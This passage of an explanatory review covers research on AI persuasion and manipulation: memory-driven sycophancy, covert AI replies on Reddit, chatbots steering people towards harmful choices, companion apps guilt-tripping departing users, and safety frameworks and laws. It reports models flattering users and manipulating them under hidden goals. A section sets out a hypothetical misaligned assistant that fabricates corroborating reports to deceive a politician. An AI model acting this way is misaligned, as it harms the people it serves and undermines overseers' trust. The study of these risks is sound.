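The memory systems probably cause this by leaving things out. Mem0 kept only one or two short notes on each moral conversation, and these tended to record what the user believed but not how the assistant had responded. When the assistant had argued with the user instead of supporting them, the switching rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7% with Zep's notes but hardly changed with Mem0's. When the user had accepted the correction, the rate with Mem0's notes fell from 42.1% to 6.9%.

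When the user had been right, the same notes led a model to the correct answer 72–87% of the time on dilemmas it had at first got wrong. Memory seems to pull the model towards the user's opinion whether or not that opinion is sound, so two users with opposite principles could get opposite advice about the same situation.

Deferring to the user's own principles on a moral question is somewhat defensible, but here it meant approving of something most people think is wrong, because the dilemmas came from a collection that excludes controversial norms. The conversations were artificial, and the study didn't cover the memory features built into ChatGPT or Claude, which may retain more of what the assistant said.

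Memory also affects tone. In *OP-Bench* (2026), models with memory switched on used more deferential and agreeable phrases with simulated users of every background. The shift was much the same for all of them, so it wasn't tailored to the person. The models had also been told to act as the user's friend, which may have encouraged the softer tone.

### Five days of advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind researchers, examined how personalisation affects users. The researchers randomly assigned 992 people to one of three versions of a chatbot, which they talked to about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One version kept no information from earlier sessions, another received summaries of them, and the third had a description of the person based on a long questionnaire.

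How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on which version they had. Personalisation did change some of their attitudes and behaviour around seeking advice and sharing information. The study had about 330 people per version, fewer than the 380 the researchers wanted to reliably detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed smaller effects.

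If people feel close to a chatbot mainly because they keep using it, switching off its memory would do little to weaken any influence that comes from that closeness. But five days is short compared with the months that Barnes worried about.

### The experiment on Reddit

ChangeMyView is a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion, others argue against it, and the original poster awards a "delta" to any reply that changes their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without telling anyone on the forum. Their extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*, describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random:

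- Generic. The models saw only the post.
- Personalised. The models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from up to 100 of their earlier posts and comments.
- Community-matched. The researchers trained a model on replies that had won deltas in the past, so that it would write in the forum's style.

For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the comments for harmful content.

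| Replies | Share that won a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-matched | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Written by ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

Personalised replies did 1.2 percentage points better than generic ones. With roughly 160 posts of each kind, the margin of error on that difference is about 8 points either way, so the experiment can't show whether the personal details helped. As in the live conversations, the comparison measured only what a profile adds, because the generic replies also answered an argument the person had just set out at length.

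Community-matched replies did about half as well as the others, which might mean that imitating a group's style doesn't help. But they all came from one retrained version of GPT-4o, while the others came from three different models, so something other than style may have made them worse.

The AI's large lead over ordinary users is also hard to interpret. People chose which posts to answer, and many probably wrote a quick comment, while the AI posted the best of 16 attempts. The researchers also had to drop more than half of the posts they had replied to, because these were later deleted. If some kinds of reply made people more likely to delete a post, the results would be biased.

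The main ethical objection is that nobody on the forum had agreed to take part. The researchers had a model guess people's ethnicity and politics, then used the guesses to try to change their minds. The university's ethics committee had approved the plan, and the researchers intended to tell the forum afterwards. Secrecy has a scientific purpose, since people who know they are in an experiment may behave differently, but it also denied them the chance to refuse. The researchers did not publish the study, so these figures come from a few pages of summary.

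According to the abstract, no user raised the concern that an AI had written the comments. The comments were public, so thousands of people could have noticed something odd about them, whereas only the recipient could do so in a private chat.

### Tailored advertisements on Meta

For *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues paid to run AI-written ads on Meta's services in the United Kingdom to promote a travel article from *The Guardian*. They had language models tailor the text to women, men, young adults or people aged 55 and over in one of three ways: imitating the group's way of speaking, adding themes associated with the group, or emphasising parts of the article likely to interest it. They compared these versions with a generic text and with a picture without text. The table gives the percentage of people reached who responded, for example by liking,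 sharing or commenting.

| Audience | Picture only | Generic text | Group's way of speaking | Added themes | Selected emphasis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26 | 21 | 27 | 26 | 25 |
| Men | 21 | 22 | 20 | 24 | 21 |
| Aged 18–24 | 24 | 20 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Aged 55 and over | 13 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 19 |

In the researchers' statistical model, no kind of tailoring reliably increased responses overall, and imitating older people's way of speaking reduced responses from older people. The raw percentages are slightly more favourable to tailoring. Ads with added themes did better than the generic text in all four audiences, with overall response rates of about 23% and 21%. By a simple test, a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in thirty. But the researchers tried three kinds of tailoring, so the chance that at least one would look this good by luck is closer to one in ten.

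The picture alone did as well overall as the generic text, so the words may hardly have mattered for this article. A "like" also doesn't mean that someone changed their mind. Meta's software still controlled who saw which ad within each audience, as in the 2017 Facebook campaigns, so El Fraihi and colleagues don't attribute the differences to the wording alone.

They also surveyed 800 people from the same four groups. Women, men and young adults most often picked the generic text as the most appealing, although it had done no better than the others on Meta. This is another reason to be careful with experiments that only ask people which message they prefer.

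Tailoring had a clearer effect on who saw the ads. When the researchers set no target audience, Meta showed the picture-only ad to an audience that was 63% male. Adding text in a style aimed at women reduced this to 54%. Text emphasising what might interest young adults raised their share of the audience from 41% to 49%, but text in a style aimed at older people cut older people's share from 14% to 8%. An advertiser who writes for older readers could therefore reach fewer of them, even if the text would have appealed to them.

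### What it costs to persuade a voter

Meta's software finds an audience for an ad, but a campaign that wants voters to talk to its chatbot has to get them to start a conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, included the cost of doing so. In two experiments with 10,417 participants, chatbots running Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were about as persuasive as videos, including real campaign ads. In the first experiment, both methods raised support for cheaper college fees for illegal immigrants by about 13 percentage points immediately and by about 5 points some five weeks later. The researchers used the lasting effect to calculate

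cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / increase in the chance that this person supports the policy

Researchers tried three ways of recruiting people to talk to a chatbot. Ads on Meta cost $3.68 per conversation, and dividing that by a persuasion rate of 0.05 gives $74 per person persuaded. Offering people a dollar to talk lowered this to $53, and recruiting them through the survey platform Prolific lowered it to $48. For traditional advertising, the researchers assumed a price of $50 per thousand views and an effect of 0.05 percentage points, which gives $100 per person persuaded. *Are AI chatbots a threat to democracy?* (Hedrih, 2026) gives the chatbot range in the published version as $48 to $75.

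The $100 estimate depends on a very pessimistic assumption about ads. People in a survey have to watch a video, while people at home can ignore it, so the researchers asked 12 experts how much of the measured effect would remain in the real world. The median answer was 14%. The researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, and assumed that chatbots would keep 100% of their effect. At 14%, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter. Even at 1%, it would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter at Google's prices of $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. Chatbots may therefore be far more expensive than ads.

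A "persuaded voter" here is someone who comes to support a policy, which may not change how they vote. The estimate compares conversation with broadcasting. It doesn't measure the effect of using personal data, because the chatbots adapted to what people typed and the researchers describe no profile of each person.

Chen and colleagues concluded that traditional methods are easier to scale up. A month of YouTube ads could reach 42 million people and persuade about 21,000. Recruiting through Prolific would persuade 5,500, because it has only about 110,000 active users in the United States. Showing the paid Meta invitation to 130 million adults might persuade 57,000, more than the YouTube ads, but would mean reaching three times as many people. The Meta estimate also depends on people responding to a campaign's invitation as readily as they did to a university's.

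In Chen and colleagues' later experiments with newer models, chatbots were about one and a half times as persuasive as a campaign video on immigration. If that advantage lasted, the cost per persuaded voter would fall by about a third.

### Why large effects haven't appeared

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports little evidence that anyone is using conversational AI to persuade people maliciously at scale, although it thinks this may change. In experiments, a conversation with an AI can move opinion by around 10 points, and ChatGPT alone has more than a billion weekly users. If the experimental results carried over directly to everyday use, AI persuasion should be easy to see by now.

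Felix Simon, who studies the effects of AI on society at Oxford, argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026) that persuasiveness is the easy part. Getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still.

The Meta invitation gives a rough idea of how much attention matters. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If each of those conversations moved opinion by 10 points, the average shift among everyone who saw the invitation would be 0.09 points. An experiment would need about 1.2 million people in each group to detect that, by the earlier sample-size formula, and opinion polls would not detect it. The lack of visible effects is consistent with Simon's argument, but also with chatbots strongly influencing a small number of people.

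Simon's point about attention applies best to a campaign that has to attract people to its own chatbot, and much less to a company whose assistant people already consult every day. But something would also have to lead that assistant to push one side. David Rand, who helped run one of the election experiments, says in Marketplace's *Candidates campaign for AI attention* (2026) that a conversation of about six minutes had perhaps three to four times the effect of a standard political ad. The chatbot's only goal in that experiment was to change people's choice of candidate.

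An assistant without such a goal could still influence people's opinions without changing the average. If it leans towards what each user already thinks, as the models in Jain and colleagues' study sometimes did, it might move left-leaning users further left and right-leaning users further right. To detect this, researchers would have to follow the same people over time and compare users of the assistant with similar non-users.

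Another reply is that outsiders can't see tailored persuasion. Daily Maverick's *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* (2026) points out that only the recipient sees a private message, so watchdogs can't track it, and journalists and public outcry can't expose it as they would a misleading poster. The lack of known cases therefore doesn't prove that there are none. But the privacy of these messages isn't evidence that such campaigns exist, and it explains the lack of known cases better than the lack of known effects, since a large enough campaign would change votes even if only the recipients saw its messages.

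Campaigns may also be slow to adopt the technology. Two weeks before the American elections of November 2026, the campaigns that Marketplace described were mainly trying to improve how voters' chatbots described them. Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to stand for office, had built a system to track these descriptions. The group found that chatbots gave confused answers about one Denver-area race, for a seat on the regional transit board. A candidate in that race arranged for the election website Ballotpedia to carry profiles of him and his opponents, so that chatbots would have a source showing that the race existed.

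This approach avoids the attention problem, because the voter starts the conversation. The message is also generic, since every chatbot and every voter can get the same profile. But the candidate can't control what a chatbot does with the profile, or know what it tells each voter. A chatbot that remembers its users might tell a commuter about the candidate's plans for bus routes and tell a taxpayer what those plans would cost.

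## Manipulation and the safeguards against it

Most of the experiments so far report averages, which can hide serious harm to a few people. Suppose a lender's chatbot works out which customers are desperate and pushes only them towards an expensive loan. If 10% of customers would take the loan anyway, and the pressure raises this to 30% among the desperate 1%, the overall rate rises from 10% to 10.2%. An experiment on ordinary customers would need about 356,000 people in each group to detect that reliably, while an experiment on desperate customers alone would need about 60 in each group.

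The evidence that models single out such people comes mainly from simulations, such as the one in which Williams and colleagues' model learned to target 2% of its users. Testing real people who are at risk is hard to justify, so researchers tend to leave them out. The experiments below may therefore understate how much manipulation harms the people most at risk.

Only the recipient may see a private message, and they may not realise that anything is wrong. A campaign could also make incompatible promises, such as a lower fuel tax for drivers and a higher one for cyclists. The evidence for this second danger is indirect. Jain and colleagues found that two models' explanations of policies sometimes leaned towards the user's politics, but this is selective emphasis, which is milder than making incompatible promises.

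### Steering people towards bad choices

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary decisions about either money or emotional problems. One was which fitness tracker to buy, and another was how to handle a conflict with a close friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product that might not exist or a habit of blaming oneself. People rated the options, talked with GPT-4o for at least ten turns and rated them again. GPT-4o had one of three sets of instructions:

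- Neutral: help the user choose well.
- Manipulative: covertly steer the user towards a particular harmful option.
- Manipulative with tactics: do the same, with a list of established techniques such as guilt-tripping and false urgency.

| Instructions | Money: moved to a harmful option | Money: moved to the best option | Emotional: moved to a harmful option | Emotional: moved to the best option |
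|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Manipulative | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Manipulative with tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different figures for harmful financial choices, 35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the manipulative one, but the gap is large either way. The list of tactics made almost no difference, so anyone who can write a one-line hidden goal can probably get most of the effect.

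Most people didn't notice the manipulation. Between 76% and 87% of those who talked to a manipulative version described it as helpful. In the financial decisions, 13% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive when GPT-4o had no list of tactics, and 29% did when it had one. In the emotional decisions, fewer than 10% mentioned such signs with either version.

All three versions of GPT-4o had the person's scores on a short personality test, and the manipulative ones had instructions to consider the weaknesses that go with those traits. The experiment therefore can't show whether tailoring helped. It also had no group that decided without a chatbot. Some of the gap between the versions reflects good advice from the neutral one rather than harm from the manipulative ones.

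The decisions were imaginary, so nobody lost money. Sabour and colleagues also excluded people who reported mental or physical health conditions. Among the remaining participants, those with lower self-esteem made more harmful financial choices. This fits the worry about vulnerable people, but the researchers tested many traits and the evidence for the link was fairly weak (*P* = 0.03).

A much larger study from Google DeepMind, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the United States and India. Each person gave an opinion about a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. They then read one-sided information cards or chatted with Gemini, which had a hidden goal of moving them in a set direction. Some copies of Gemini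 were told to use manipulative tactics, and others not to deceive anyone.

The published counts give the share of people who switched sides, among those who had started out opposed to what the cards or Gemini argued for:

| Topic | Information cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |

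The instruction to manipulate clearly affected switching only for supplements, but it strongly affected what Gemini wrote. In the policy conversations, the share of replies with a manipulative tactic rose from 8.8% to 30.3%. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less success, while maligning other groups and casting doubt on people's sources of information were associated with more. These are only correlations, and the researchers didn't correct for the number they tested.

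A safeguard that screens for guilt-tripping and scaremongering would therefore miss most of Gemini's influence. It is debatable whether that influence was manipulation. Gemini concealed its goal, but much of what it wrote may have been ordinary argument, so Akbulut and colleagues call the shifts "persuasive efficacy". A conversation also gives people far more material than a few cards, so comparing the two doesn't isolate an effect specific to AI.

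About 61% of people who talked to Gemini staked some of a bonus on their investment strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. Results differed most sharply between India and the other two countries. The study didn't vary what Gemini knew about people, and the researchers leave highly personalised manipulation of vulnerable groups to future work.

### Companions that won't let go

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined how six companion apps, which offer friendship or romance with an AI character, respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four messages with a character and then said it was leaving. The researchers looked for replies meant to keep the user from leaving. Some used guilt, and others hinted at something the user would miss.

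| App | Manipulative replies | Showed advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Yes |
| Talkie | 57.0% | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | No |

The average without Flourish is 37.4%. Flourish is a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, and was the only one that sold no premium extras. De Freitas and colleagues see this as evidence that commercial aims shape the apps' behaviour. But Chai carried advertisements and had the lowest rate of the other five, so the source of revenue doesn't fully explain the differences. Some of these apps let users create their own characters, and a character written as a jealous lover may beg people to stay even if the company never decided that it should.

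To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 people chat with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with a polite farewell or with one of five manipulative lines taken from the apps. All five lines kept people longer than the polite farewell did. People stayed for an average of 16 seconds and sent 0.2 messages after the polite farewell, compared with 98 seconds and 3.6 messages after "before you go, I want to say one more thing".

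Curiosity and anger, rather than enjoyment, accounted for much of this. Among people who wrote back after a manipulative line, about three-quarters repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, even when the companion had pretended to grab them by the arm.

None of this required tailoring. The apps used these tactics after four messages, and everyone in the same experimental group read the same line. The "one more thing" line kept people chatting over half a minute longer than the next best line, so an app might gain little by choosing lines to suit each person. A minute and a half is little time to lose in one evening, but a companion could do this every evening, and the experiment tested only one goodbye.

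### Who pays for the conversation

A companion app that sells advertisements or subscriptions earns more when people stay longer. General chatbots are moving in a similar direction. In October 2025, Meta announced that from 16 December it would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose which posts and advertisements to show them. Meta gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and later sees advertisements for hiking boots. It said conversations about religion, politics, health and similar subjects wouldn't affect the advertisements.

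OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. It promised that they wouldn't influence ChatGPT's answers, that it wouldn't sell users' data to advertisers, and that users could turn off personalised advertising. In the earlier notation, OpenAI would use *u* to help choose the advertisement beside a reply, but the advertiser wouldn't affect the reply *y*. If OpenAI keeps the first promise, users can at least tell which text is advertising.

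The promise doesn't cover every motive for manipulation. A company that earns money from attention has a reason to reward its model for holding attention, and doing so would change θ even if no advertiser influenced an answer. A chatbot's operator may also have its own motives. Daily Maverick describes a hypothetical nurse who has told her employer's chatbot about her divorce and her debts, and then asks it whether to accept extra shifts at a reduced rate. The hospital is short of staff, and the chatbot has enough information about her to choose an argument that would persuade her to accept.

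### Fraud and coordinated accounts

Fraud can be profitable even if the message works on very few people, so a method with a small average effect may be enough. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues reported in 2024 that 54% of recipients clicked a link in tailored emails that an AI system had researched and written by itself. Emails by human experts did equally well, while ordinary spam had a click rate of 12%. Each group had only about 25 people, and the gap between the AI's emails and the spam probably reflects better writing as well as better targeting. Recipients who click a link would also have to take several more steps before losing money.

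One operator can also use AI to pose as many people at once. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, January 2026) describes networks of AI-controlled accounts with lasting identities and memories. These accounts could join a community, adapt to its members and create the impression that everyone there already agrees. Unlike in a private chat, part of the persuasion comes from the number of people who seem to agree.

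The article gives a warning and a set of proposals but doesn't measure how well a swarm would work. The Reddit experiment provides some mixed evidence, since the AI's comments went unnoticed but those written in the forum's own style did worse than the others.

### Persuading the overseers

In all these cases, a person or company sets the goal. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its makers didn't intend, might instead use persuasion for its own purposes, including on the people who supervise it. The essay *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* illustrates this with a politician whose AI assistant is trying to get rid of his longtime adviser. The assistant has given excellent advice for months, and ignoring it once hurt the politician badly. It now reports that the adviser is undermining him. A think tank's analysis and many emails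 from constituents seem to support this claim, but the same AI helped produce them.

Some arithmetic shows why this could work. Suppose the politician thinks there is a 2% chance that the adviser is disloyal. He believes that his assistant would report 90% of disloyal advisers and wrongly accuse 1% of loyal ones. After an accusation, he should put the chance of disloyalty at

(0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.01) ≈ 65%

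If the think tank's report seems equally reliable and he treats it as independent evidence, the figure rises to over 99%, but the report should add almost nothing if the assistant wrote it.

If the politician also thinks there is a 5% chance that the assistant has an agenda and would accuse the adviser regardless of the facts, his estimate after the first accusation is only 24%. The danger therefore depends heavily on whether people treat the system as a possible adversary.

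The essay rejects the claim that governments will adopt AI slowly, arguing that they are already adopting it. It also argues that officials will not resist beliefs that threaten their interests, because trusting a very capable adviser will usually be in their interest and those who distrust it will fall behind. It doubts that other people would expose the lie, because the assistant chooses what the politician reads and can summarise the objections unfairly.

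Such a system can still influence only people who use it or read what it produces, and it earns their trust by being right about things they can check. If somebody uncovers a lie, all of that trust is at risk. Officials also have rivals, journalists and colleagues who gain by uncovering mistakes, and people adapt when strange things start happening. A system could avoid outright lies by choosing which facts to present, which is safer for it but gives it less control over what people conclude.

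The essay assumes an AI far more capable than today's, one that outperforms people at every job they can do remotely. Much of its argument also assumes that different AI systems would work together. The persuasion experiments can't test this scenario because their chatbots had no record of giving good advice. The essay's proposed defences include keeping AI systems across a government from sharing a large memory and setting rival systems to check one another. Both would help make a second report more independent of the first.

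### What developers have promised

Several developers publish frameworks that list dangerous abilities and the steps the company will take when a model acquires one. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. A model reaches it if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings. The company told Axios that its new tests for this include human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

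Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the version published in April, works roughly like this:

1. The company tests a new model before its first release outside the company.
2. If the results pass an "alert threshold", it examines how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a plan.
3. If the model reaches the critical level, the company may release it only after judging that safeguards have made the remaining risk acceptable.

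The last step includes considering whether other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards. This makes sense for a single company, since holding back one model would achieve little if users could switch to another. It also lets careless competitors lower the standard.

The threshold concerns large-scale harm by outsiders who misuse a model. It is a poor fit for harm to a small group, a company's own commercial use, or a model that has learned to manipulate because users rewarded it. The April version introduced a lower level of concern for some other dangers but not for manipulation. King (2026) calls the threshold "exploratory" in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* and says the company's next tests will cover audio, video and images. An outside review, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the update but criticises its reliance on internal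 judgement with little external accountability.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as one of four categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, but removed it from the framework in April 2025. The company said it would instead address persuasion through its Model Spec (a document that describes how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

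Those measures may stop a campaign from openly using ChatGPT to lobby voters. But a rule about behaviour doesn't commit OpenAI to measuring how persuasive a new model is, or to holding it back. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected that OpenAI had not even kept persuasion among the categories it was researching. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a matter for society and regulators.

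After its models had broken into another company's systems, OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes how the company now isolates models from the internet during training and monitors what they do. Isolation limits which computers a model can reach, but not what it writes to the people it is meant to talk to.

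### What the law covers

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI practices that use subliminal or deceptive techniques, or that exploit people's vulnerabilities because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. As Akbulut and colleagues point out, the ban applies only if the practice causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It might well cover the lender's chatbot that targets desperate borrowers, but it probably wouldn't cover a companion chatbot that keeps someone chatting for another 80 seconds, even if it did so to millions of people.

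A regulator would also have to find the case, which may be hard because the victim may have thought the chatbot was helpful. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models applies earlier, since it calls for developers of the most capable models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. It too defines manipulation mainly by its results. Akbulut and colleagues argue for counting manipulative tactics as well, because a developer can observe those before anyone is harmed. But in their own study, Gemini changed many minds while using few of the tactics they counted, so a count of tactics would be an incomplete measure.

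California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue. These duties address some of the most serious risks, but an operator could meet all of them and still offer a companion that makes adults feel guilty for leaving.

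China's December 2025 draft rules on humanlike AI services dealt with that more directly. They would require a companion service to stop promptly when a user asks to leave, by button or keyword, and not to obstruct the user. An inspector can check such a rule much as De Freitas and colleagues did, without proving harm. But the rule covers only the moment when a user tries to leave, so a companion can still be manipulative earlier in the conversation.

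### Labels

A label can tell people that a message comes from an AI, that it was tailored to them, or that somebody paid for it. The evidence on the first two is discouraging. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on more than 1,600 Americans, who shifted their opinions about as much whether or not a label named AI as the author. Carrella and colleagues found that microtargeted messages kept their persuasive advantage even when people were warned about the targeting.

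The manipulation experiments are consistent with this. In both Sabour and colleagues' study and the Google DeepMind one, the AI influenced people who knew they were talking to an AI but didn't know what it was trying to achieve. A label that named the goal ("this assistant earns a commission on the second fund") might work better, because people would know which advice to doubt. But it would depend on the company's honesty, and it wouldn't help if training had given the model a tendency that the company hadn't noticed.

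Even if labels don't make AI-written messages less persuasive, they let people choose to avoid those messages and give regulators a simple rule to enforce.

### Control over memory

If a user can inspect and delete what a chatbot has stored about her, she can limit how much it knows about her weaknesses. Deleting this information may also make its answers less flattering, since Jain and colleagues found that memory profiles made several models more sycophantic. But she also loses the benefits of stored information. For example, she has to explain her allergies again every time she asks for a recipe.

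Deleting a system's memory of a user doesn't affect what she reveals in her next message, what an operator adds to the prompt about her, or what the model learned from other people. It also doesn't remove the trust she has built up in the system.

The list of stored facts also doesn't show everything the model infers. A user who sees "works nights" and "recently divorced" may not realise that the model can infer from the two together that she is likely to accept a bad offer at two in the morning.

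### Audits with test accounts

Auditors can get round the lack of witnesses by setting up test accounts with different histories. De Freitas and colleagues' study of companion apps shows that outsiders can do this without a company's help, at least for behaviour that appears within a few messages.

Manipulation is harder to detect when it targets few users. If a chatbot manipulates one kind of user in 50, auditors who pick profiles at random need 149 of them for a 95% chance of including at least one target. If it manipulates one kind in 1,000, they need about 3,000. They also have to test each profile repeatedly, because a model's replies vary by chance. Auditors can save effort by concentrating on people whom someone would profit from exploiting, such as gamblers or recent widows. But they would then miss a model that had learned to target an unexpected group, such as the users who liked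 red in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

An invented history may also lack clues that a real one contains. Real users could donate their conversations instead, as the students in Jain and colleagues' study did, but the people with the most to hide may be the least willing. Comparing replies shows only that a chatbot treats people differently. Researchers need experiments with people to learn whether the difference harms anyone, and these are slow and expensive. Google DeepMind has published the materials for its experiments so that others can run the same tests on other companies' models.
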